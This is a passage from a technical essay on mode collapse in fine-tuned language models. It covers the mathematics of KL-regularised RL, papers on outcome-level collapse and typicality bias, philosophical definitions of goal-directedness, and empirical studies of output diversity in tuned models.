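The optimal policy can be written as the reference model's distribution multiplied by a factor f = π/π_ref, and perhaps only this factor is like an agent. On this view, the reference model is the agent's environment, a world of text with its own rules about what tends to follow what, and f can change that world only a little. The KL penalty limits the change because the KL divergence is the average of log f over the policy's outputs. In the fourth-power example, f is about 1.7 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.11 for C, and the divergence is 0.46 bits.

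This decomposition usefully ignores narrowness that was already in the reference model. When both models assign 99% probability to "4" after "2 + 2 =", f is close to one, so the agent contributes almost nothing. In the stories that all ended at a wedding, the grammar and most of the plot would come from the reference model, and only the tendency towards weddings would come from the agent.

When the reward is for the whole text, the factor for a token can also depend on what is likely to follow it. The best policy multiplies the token's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations after that token, then rescales. Suppose the reference model gives two words in a story equal probability. After the first word, 10% of its continuations reach a wedding, and after the second, 1% do. If a wedding earns a reward of 1, a story without one earns 0, and β is about 0.22,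 then exp(1/β) is 100 and the averages are 10.9 and 1.99. The best policy therefore chooses the first word 85% of the time, before any wedding has appeared.

This resembles planning, but a predictor given text saying that the story ends at a wedding would choose the same word 91% of the time. Any change to the model, including a change in temperature, also produces a factor f. Calling f an agent is therefore a choice of description until there is evidence of how the network computes it. Any definition of goals under which every policy fits some utility function has a similar problem.

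### Collapse that follows from the objective

According to recent theoretical work, some mode collapse would remain even if developers applied reinforcement learning perfectly. People have often blamed mode collapse on faults in how developers apply it, such as too little exploration.

GX-Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of two outputs under π\*. Z cancels, which leaves

log(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

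When developers train models on mathematics, they commonly give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The last term is then zero for any two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct solution was fifteen times as likely as another before training, it is still fifteen times as likely at the optimum. When the rewards differ, β affects which output is more likely. In one of the paper's simulations, a common output had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the rarer output would become more likely than the common one once β fell below about 0.13, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

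When correct answers all earn the same reward, the objective neither adds nor removes variety among them, so "collapse" is a strong word for this case. If all three answers in the earlier example were correct, the optimum would leave their probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across different values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Unless that initial preference was already overwhelming, the optimum would have included both numbers, so something about the training process must have removed one.

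Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They analyse a simplified model with one adjustable score for each outcome. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under exact gradient ascent on expected reward, the probabilities p of two outcomes i and j, with advantages a, change according to

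d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

When two outcomes are equally good, the policy samples the more common one more often, so training reinforces it more often and makes it more common still. Suppose A and B are both correct, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers make up the other 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2, but A's score rises at a rate of 0.10 and B's at 0.06.

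Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable even with equal rewards, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities change only through sampling noise. In the example, the advantages shrink as the wrong answers disappear, so the drift towards A continues ever more slowly. By the time wrong answers are down to 1%, A is nearly four times as likely as B, up from 1.7 times at the start, which is a large change but still far from total collapse. They also say that the result holds whatever the entropy bonus or KL penalty, but strictly it applies to expected reward alone. A KL penalty counteracts the drift, and its optimum keeps every option that the reference model had.

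Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show that the drift can be severe. In their grid world, two end points had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. They trained a policy using GRPO, a common method that samples a group of attempts and compares each reward with the group's average, along with an entropy bonus. The policy found both end points early in training, but by the end it went to the one with more paths nearly 100% of the time. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had occurred in the group, the policy kept visiting both end points, though it still used only a few of the paths to each.

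The same correction helped language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions. Models trained with ordinary GRPO found 16% of the valid solutions for causal puzzles, 32% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes and 10% for a logic task. Models trained with the correction found 44%, 90% and 61%.

GX-Chen and colleagues use a different remedy. They raise the rewards of good answers that have low probability under the reference model by just enough to even out the final probabilities. In the test with 1 and 2, many of the runs then gave both numbers about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward. In both papers, reward produced the varied policy as much as the collapsed one, and the policies differ because the developers calculated the reward differently.

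### Rewards that never run out

Before either paper, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn had blamed mode collapse on how common algorithms use rewards, in a post titled *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. In their example, a model must complete "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the expected reward. It raises a word's score when the actual reward is higher than the estimate and lowers the score when the reward is lower.

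In their example, the estimate starts at zero and always jumps to the latest reward. The model first outputs "wedding", whose reward exceeds the estimate by 1, and the word's probability rises from 50% to 73%. Then it outputs "party", whose reward is 0.5 below the new estimate, so the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%. The estimate has now dropped to 0.5, so the reward for the next "wedding" exceeds it again and the probability rises to 88%. This can repeat forever, so a fixed and fairly small difference in reward produces unlimited reinforcement, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 100%.

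As a fix, Turner proposed comparing each reward with an estimate for the particular word instead of for the situation. Once the algorithm has learned that "wedding" earns 1, the reward matches the estimate, so choosing "wedding" again produces no update. In the example, the model ends up choosing "wedding" a little over 60% of the time. Einhorn tested this on a tiny transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. With PPO, a standard algorithm, the model quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. With the modified version, it did not settle on a single strategy, but its results varied between runs and it may have been drifting towards random play.

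The collapse does not depend on the swings in the estimate. If the estimate always equaled the policy's average reward, the reward for "wedding" would still exceed it until the policy stopped producing "party", as the equation of Sinha and colleagues implies. Readers had objected that the swings were a fault of the example's learning rate and that textbooks already explain how to avoid them. Another reader pointed out that total collapse is sometimes desirable, for instance when it eliminates an action that injures a human coworker. Turner later added that empirical evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had assumed, though he stood by the analysis under its assumptions.

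### Raters who prefer familiar text

A reward can also favour one answer over another that is just as good, because of how people judge text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may give higher marks to conventional text. The paper models the reward as

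r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is how useful the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's log probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for π\* gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally useful responses, the last factor is constant, so the optimum is the base model's distribution raised to a power greater than one. With α = 3 and β = 1, the power is four, as in the three-answer example. This sharpens the distribution, which equal rewards without the bias would not do.

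*Verbalized Sampling* measures α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. It contains 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. People tended to rate the more typical response in a pair as more helpful. α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models was used to measure typicality. For each increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality, the odds that the more typical response was rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

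The bias is probably real, but how much collapse it causes is less clear. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clearer text may also be more typical, so part of α may reflect actual quality. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the whole response's log probability. The exponent is then only 1.03 if β is 0.1, but nearly 4 if β is 0.001. Typicality bias also keeps equally useful answers in the same order of probability, as lowering the temperature does, so it cannot by itself explain the numbers text-davinci-002 produces most often.

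The paper's remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it repeats the same joke when asked for one but gives five different jokes when asked for a list. In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

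Asking for probabilities may not be essential to verbalized sampling. In the paper's own tests on jokes, the diversity score was 30 for direct requests, 58.8 for a plain list and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent benefit over asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for all of them and 87% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling. Both methods show that the model could still produce much of the variety missing from repeated single answers. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning had left the model fixed on one particular joke. It is compatible with a model that tries to please the user, since a user who asks for five jokes wants five different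 ones.

### Trained by reward or pursuing it

All these results concern what developers optimise a model for, which is low log loss for a base model and high reward for a model trained with reinforcement learning. What the model itself optimises, if anything, is a separate question. Few people would conclude from a base model's training that it wants low loss, and the conclusion that a model trained with reinforcement learning wants high reward needs evidence too.

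During reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that determines how far and in which direction the algorithm changes the network's weights. After training, the model can keep producing the same outputs without any reward. A reader of Turner and Einhorn's post argued that a system should act almost entirely on whatever it confidently knows to be best. Turner replied that he does not see reward as indicating to an AI what is best. In his view, reward shapes decision-making circuits in the network, and these may then select what is best by some other standard.

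A model that learned to answer C because C earned a reward may have a habit of answering C after similar questions, may work out what a rater would like and say that, or may be pursuing some further result that C happened to bring about during training. On the training questions, all three would give C with the same probability and get the same reward, so the reward would not favour one over another. Training could still favour a model that works out consequences if the questions were varied enough that no simple habit did well on all of them.

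A model can also learn to produce low-entropy outputs without being trained on reward. Suppose developers train one model with reinforcement learning until it gives C 99% of the time, then train a second model with log loss to predict the first model's outputs. If the second model learns perfectly, it will also give C 99% of the time, with the same entropy. It might have copied a habit, or it might have learned to pursue whatever the first model pursued, if that was the easiest way to predict the first model's outputs.

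## What would count as goal-directed behaviour

A habit that leads to some result can look exactly like the pursuit of that result until something gets in the way. The psychologist William James illustrated this in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers it, they press against the card and never move around its edge. Romeo also goes straight towards Juliet when the way is clear, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way past. Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it ends at the magnet.

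In James's second pair of examples, air bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar and stay there, while a frog in the same position swims about until it finds its way down and around the rim. James used this choice of means to decide which behaviour belonged to psychology. Whether a language model is goal-directed is a narrower question, because a system could change its means to reach an end without having a mind in James's sense.

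Getting around one obstacle may not be enough to show that a system is goal-directed. James describes an experiment in which a physiologist put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. After the physiologist amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that the frog's spinal cord was acting for a purpose, arguing that a gun does not fire its left barrel because the right one is empty. James did not commit himself. The spinal cord might instead contain a second reflex that takes over when the acid is still there. A series of unfamiliar obstacles would be a better test, because a system with a fixed set of reflexes should eventually meet an obstacle that none of them can overcome.

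### Any behaviour maximises something

Decision theorists usually represent goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This framework makes it easy to attribute a goal to text-davinci-002 when someone asks it for a random number, by using a utility function that ranks 97 above all other numbers.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah set out why a description like this explains nothing. For any system at all, one can define

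U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

If a utility function U gives 1, the highest possible score, to whatever the system does at each step, the system maximises U however it behaves. A rock, for example, maximises a utility function that rewards lying still. Shah's critics accept this much. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, makes the same point with the example of a creature that only twitches.

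Writing down U requires already knowing everything the system does, so U predicts nothing new. Saying that the system "prefers 97" has the same defect. By contrast, "Romeo wants to reach Juliet" is much shorter than a list of his movements, and it also predicts how he will respond to obstacles he has not yet met, such as locked doors and rivers.

Shah was criticising an argument from consistency. Someone who would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana can end up with the original fruit and three pennies fewer. Theorems about cases like this show that an agent with consistent preferences will act as though it maximises expected utility, but not that it has goals in the ordinary sense, because twitching can also be described as maximising expected utility. Shah later agreed that the description is informative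 if we also know how the system would behave in other circumstances. A useful definition of goal-directedness therefore has to take into account the system's behaviour in other circumstances, or outcomes beyond its own actions.

### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without utility functions. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the right answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong one. Another example is a building crew, who will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard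 balls in motion are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

Flint points out that this definition is very close to that of a system with attractors, so unsurprisingly, text-davinci-002's essays about bugs seem to meet it. Janus's edited openings would be the starting states, and the recurring last sentence would be the target.

But a ball in a valley also qualifies as an optimising system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. So does a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. Flint accepts both examples, but says that the tree is not a goal-directed agent. Text that keeps returning to one ending may therefore be an optimising system like the ball and the tree, and further evidence is needed to show that it is also a goal-directed agent.

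Some of that evidence could come from the kinds of disturbance a system can overcome. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there, just as the filings stop at the card. A capable robot in the valley whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, in that the robot makes the system robust to many more disturbances than gravity does.

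Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Altering a few memory cells might make the robot carry the ball to the top of the hill, but no comparable change would make the ball roll there by itself. Language models do well on this measure for a reason unrelated to goals. A pure predictor continues whatever text it receives, so changing one word of a prompt can change how its story ends.

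Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, had earlier criticised a looser definition, under which a system optimises for something if there is more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. By that definition, a bottle cap optimises for water staying in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimises for his bank balance, since he could not earn money without a liver.

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, because the water starts in the target state and molecules that escape don't tend to return. On the liver, Flint thinks it is a mistake to single out one part of a working person as the optimiser.

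Filan's objection still applies to much of what people say about fine-tuned models. An evasive answer to "Are bugs real?" may well serve a developer's wish to avoid controversy, just as a bottle cap, which is only a rigid object of the right shape, serves the wish of whoever bottled the water. In both cases the goal is real but belongs to the designer.

Removing a system and checking whether the outcome changes is a poor test of optimisation, because it can miss systems that optimise as well as count systems that don't. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes systems that optimise for a result but make no difference to it. For example, a guard may spend all night holding a door shut without knowing that someone has locked it from the other side. The guard is trying to keep the door shut, even though it would have stayed shut anyway.

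### When actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a different experiment, which keeps the system the same and changes the consequences of its actions. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They contrast a firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any agent could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that has found its most profitable price will change it when it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price.

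Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left.

Suppose an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. Heading left now gives a 70% chance of cheese. The cheese is where it was, and the mouse likes it as much as before, but a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should now head left. A mouse with a habit of heading right will keep doing so. If the experimenter also moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, heading right becomes the best choice again, and the experimenter can't tell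 the two mice apart because both head right.

Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in a causal model with a second variable that represents the rule behind it. The rule for the mouse's position includes how slippery the ice is, and the rule for the mouse's choice is a decision rule. The experimenter changes one of the other rules and observes whether the decision rule changes in response. The algorithm uses the pattern of responses to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives of those decisions, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess the objective in advance.

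The agent has to be aware of the change. The mouse could learn about the ice from repeated trials, and a person could hear about it. If the experimenter changed the ice secretly, just before a single trial, even a mouse that cared only about cheese would go the wrong way.

Under this requirement, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent but the finished policy in general is not, because the policy would only behave differently after retraining. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

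A language model's weights are usually fixed after training, but its input can describe a change in the consequences of its actions or include the results of earlier ones. If the model then changes its behaviour in a way that serves the supposed goal, it has adapted without retraining. Researchers can therefore test a trained model for this kind of adaptation by changing the facts in the prompt.

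### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, whereas the method of Kenton and colleagues only gives a yes or no. They also objected that the method's answer depends on how one draws the causal model. If one models the cheese's position as something the mouse sees on each trial, rather than as a rule the experimenter changes, the algorithm finds no agent, even though the mouse behaves identically.

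Their alternative follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them to predict it. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, and it works like this:

1. Choose the decision to study, and a utility function U over some outcome.
2. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, find the policy with the highest entropy that achieves it. This assumes something about how well the system does and as little as possible about how it does it.
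3. Use each of these policies to predict the system's actual decisions. Measure accuracy by the average log probability given to each decision, and keep the most accurate policy.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess over the available options.

When there is only one decision, the policies in the second step all have the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s]),

where d is the decision, s is what the system can observe, and β sets how strongly the policy favours better options. It chooses at random when β is zero, takes the best option when β is very large, and takes the worst one when β is very negative. With n options, the score is

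max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n).

In the paper's example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is −0.50 nats. A uniform guess gets −0.69 nats, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for two options.

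Multiplying the utility function by a constant does not change the score. The score is zero for a policy that chooses at random and for any outcome the decision cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because the utility function predicts both equally well.

An invented example makes the difference from entropy clear. A signal shows "left" or "right" with equal probability, and a system answers with one of the two words. Saying "left" also lights a lamp, and saying "right" leaves it dark. Three policies get the following scores, in bits:

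| Policy | Entropy of the answer, given the signal | Score for matching the signal | Score for lighting the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "left" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matches the signal 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that always outputs "left" has zero entropy, but it matches the signal only half the time. The utility function for matching therefore predicts its answers no better than chance. The second policy has higher entropy but is more directed towards matching.

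The last column is a problem because a system that always says "left" gets a perfect score for lighting the lamp, even though the lamp may have nothing to do with why it gives that answer. We can test this by rewiring the lamp so that "right" lights it and giving the system a way to find this out. If its goal was to light the lamp, it should switch to "right" rather than keep saying "left" and leave the lamp dark.

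Its score for the lamp does not fall, because the measure counts success and failure equally and the constant answer now gets one bit for keeping the lamp dark. Scoring the system across both wirings solves this. If each wiring applies half the time and the system can see which one applies, a constant answer lights the lamp on half the trials and scores zero, while a system that changes its word with the wiring scores one bit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations a system happens to encounter. They suggest that future work combine it with tests under changed conditions, like those Kenton and colleagues use, which might separate real goals from accidental ones.

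The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of situations. If the outcome is the system's own answer, the logarithm of the system's own probabilities is always a utility function that predicts the answers as well as possible. For a single prompt, the score is then log n − H, where n is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy of the output. A model's goal-directedness towards its own output is therefore just the amount by which its entropy falls short of the maximum, so inferring this kind of goal from low entropy is circular. For example, a model that answers 97 with a probability of 70%, and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers from 0 to 100, scores 3.8 bits out of a possible 6.7 for goal-directedness towards saying 97. MacDermott and colleagues remark that calculating how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

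A model with a high goal-directedness score for the text it produces may also have a further goal. If a decision affects a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system's score for the intermediate outcome is provably at least as high as its score for the later one. Suppose a model wanted a reader's approval and could affect it only through what it wrote. Its score for producing that text would be at least as high as its score for gaining approval.

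*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems with this measure, argues that methods based on a network's internal activity have their own difficulties, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The measure's sensitivity to the choice of outcome gives that conclusion some support. But comparing two specific hypotheses is easier than measuring goal-directedness in general. For example, the hypotheses "it always says 'left'" and "it wants the lamp lit" predict different words after the rewiring, and anyone can check which word the model outputs.

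### Varied actions with one result

A goal-directed system does not have to act the same way each time. The second step of the measure assumes the most varied behaviour compatible with a given level of success. Suppose three of four doors lead to cheese. One mouse chooses evenly among the three good doors, so its choice has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Another always takes the same one, so its choice has zero entropy. Both mice always get the cheese, and both score log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits for goal-directedness towards it.

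MacDermott and colleagues found a similar case in a simulated grid of forty squares, where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blew it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. Its score for the true goal fell from 37.8 nats to 18.9, because more policies could now succeed and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. When they let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. This shows that narrow behaviour can make a goal look narrower than it is, since the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be pursuing only those.

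Other goals, such as winning at rock-paper-scissors, require varied behaviour. A system that has not yet found a way to reach its goal also has a reason to try different things, as the frog under the jar does. Its behaviour should become less varied once it has found a way that works.

Gwern objected to Conjecture's entropy measurements using the example of a chess game. A mediocre player facing a grandmaster may have many equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to defeat. If the weaker player chooses with equal probability among four moves on each of thirty turns, those choices contain 60 bits of entropy. If the grandmaster wins 99% of such games, the result contains 0.08 bits. The grandmaster's moves also vary because they respond to the opponent's, so measuring how predictable either player's moves are would miss how predictable the result is.

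The same distinction separates token entropy from outcome entropy. If each text has one outcome, the total entropy divides exactly into two parts:

H(text) = H(outcome) + H(text | outcome).

The last term is the variety that remains among texts with the same outcome. A model whose stories all end at a wedding has an outcome entropy of zero, no matter what happens earlier in them. Gwern thought such a model might well have a higher entropy from token to token than an ordinary one.

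Outcome entropy is harder to measure because someone has to decide which texts count as having the same outcome. Gwern suggested converting whole texts into embeddings, lists of numbers meant to represent meaning, and seeing how they cluster. One of the Conjecture researchers had already tried this and given up because the embeddings of similar completions were far apart.

The choice of categories can also produce a false result. Nearly every answer to an English question is in English, so outcome entropy is close to zero if the answers are categorised by language. Researchers should therefore choose the categories before they look at the samples and compare the result with the base model's.

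### Telling a stock plot from a goal

Two models could both end every story at a wedding for different reasons. One might be a collapsed predictor that has learned a small set of plots and transitions that lead there, while the other chooses what to write according to whether it will bring about a wedding. Their ordinary output could be identical, so a researcher would have to change something to tell them apart.

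A model might fail to adapt only because it lacks the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests an agent's basic capabilities first, then alters its grid world in ways that keep the task equally difficult. For instance, a maze and its mirror image are equally hard, so an agent that solves only one of them probably relies on something other than the goal. For the wedding stories, a researcher could first check that the model can write a convincing elopement when asked.

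Testing what a model will sacrifice to reach an outcome is informative only if the sacrifice can become too great. A person who wants a wedding in a story will put up with an awkward scene change to get one, but may give up if it would ruin the book. A collapsed predictor may write the wedding however much it damages the story, which could look like extreme determination. The researcher needs to offer a less damaging route to the wedding as well as a more damaging one, and see whether the model takes the less damaging route.

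The hardest case is a predictor that imitates someone with a goal. A base model continuing a story about Romeo will have him climb the wall, and may even change his actions correctly when the prompt changes their consequences. A researcher can test whose goal this is by replacing Romeo with another character. If the goal is Romeo's, it should disappear from the text. If the model is following a stock plot, the plot should survive the change of character but not adapt to new circumstances. If the goal belongs to the model, it should both survive and adapt.

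| Change or measurement | The collapsed predictor | The model that seeks weddings |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of routes: give it many different openings | Joins each opening to one of a few familiar plots, sometimes abruptly | Finds a route that suits the opening, so the plots may vary widely while the ending does not |
| Changed consequences: explain that a section break will now end the story at once | Uses section breaks about as often as before | Stops using them and brings the wedding about within the existing story |
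| Obstacles: have a co-author cancel each wedding | Repeats the same proposal, or drifts into other material once the text is unlike its training data | Tries an elopement, a new couple or a change of venue, including means that were rare in training |
| Costs accepted: make one route to the wedding much worse for the story than another | Takes its usual route whatever the price | Takes the cheaper route, and gives up the wedding if every route costs too much |
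| Transfer to new settings: ask for a play, a diary or a computer game | Writes fewer weddings as the format becomes less familiar | Still reaches a wedding wherever the format allows, by means that suit it |

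## Measurements of entropy before and after fine-tuning

On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 was less well calibrated after fine-tuning than before, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that, among models trained to reason, those whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated.

Comparisons like these ask the same questions of models with different training, so they can show how much fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs and at which stage. They can't show whether the model is pursuing a goal, because they don't vary what each answer causes. For example, if saying "left" turns on a lamp, a system that always says "left" may want the lamp lit or may say "left" regardless. Changing which answer turns on the lamp could distinguish the two.

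### Random numbers and games

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran a controlled version of the favourite-number test. They compared Meta's base model Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four fine-tuned versions. One was Meta's own, and the other three came from different stages of the Tulu 3 recipe. These were supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which one was preferable, without a separate reward model.

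West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. An even spread would give each number about 9%. The base models came fairly close to this, while all the tuned models strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure of distance from an even spread, the tuned models were at least about ten times as far off as the base models. Meta's tuned model answered 7 most of the time, and the model with only supervised fine-tuning was the closest of the tuned models to an even spread. The bias remained when West and Potts used temperature to account for the difference in entropy.

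The base models also answered 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin, and people favour 7 too when asked for a random number. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have amplified a preference that the base models had learned from human text. This explanation fits text-davinci-002's preference for 97 less well, because its ranking of numbers bore little relation to its probable base model's ranking.

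When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models used the numbers much more evenly, partly because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet every tuned model produced sequences with no repeats more often than sequences with any other number of repeats. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a true random generator does. It is therefore hard to interpret writing 7 as a goal of the tuned models, because a model with that goal could have written 7 up to ten times, and they typically wrote it no more than once.

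Rock-paper-scissors is a more revealing test because the prompt gives the model a goal that varied moves help it achieve. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities and played whatever would beat its most likely move. A player who chose each move at random with equal probability would break even on average. Per hundred rounds, the larger base model had 15 more losses than wins, and its tuned versions had between 21 and 50 more losses than wins. In hide-and-seek, where hiding at random would earn a net score of about 71, the larger base model scored 51 and the best of its tuned versions scored 6.

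Here the narrower models were worse at their assigned goal. Although the prompt listed the earlier rounds, it did not explain how the opponent worked, so the models may not have known that they needed to be unpredictable. The tuned models were less predictable after a loss than after a win or a tie. They could have been adapting to the opponent, but people also tend to be less predictable after a loss, so the models may have learned this by imitation.

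### The same favourites at different companies

Models from different companies often favour the same answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted the responses into embeddings and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

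Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers make the models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, about 0.1. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score much higher even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a response comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' responses exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

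To count ideas directly, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, then had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, and in 90.2% of 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

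Shared influences are a simpler explanation for models from three companies all favouring rivers than goals that each model acquired separately in fine-tuning, since separate goals would be unlikely to match. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the comparison appears many times in every base model's training data. Raters at different companies may also share the typicality bias, which leads them to reward familiar text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share sources of data or train on text generated by other models, but they did not test any of these causes. Comparing the companies' base models would help to separate them. If the base models already favour rivers, the preference comes from human text. If only the tuned models do, raters or text from other models are more likely sources.

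When models share the same favourite answers, this is weaker evidence against a goal that similar training could give to every model, such as pleasing the user. A model with that goal might offer a river by default and something else to a user who wanted to be surprised. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, among responses they could classify, prompts asking for startling or unusual imagery reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34%. A predictor would also change its answers, because text that follows a request for originality tends to be more original.

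Nobody knows whether people would choose the river less often than the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of responses from crowdworkers for comparison, but discarded it because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### How many continuations remain

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured narrowing inside the text with a quantity called the branching factor:

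B = exp(H(text) / N),

where H is the entropy of the whole output in nats and N is its length in tokens. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same average uncertainty. A model that always chooses evenly among four tokens has a branching factor of 4, and a model that is always certain has a branching factor of 1.

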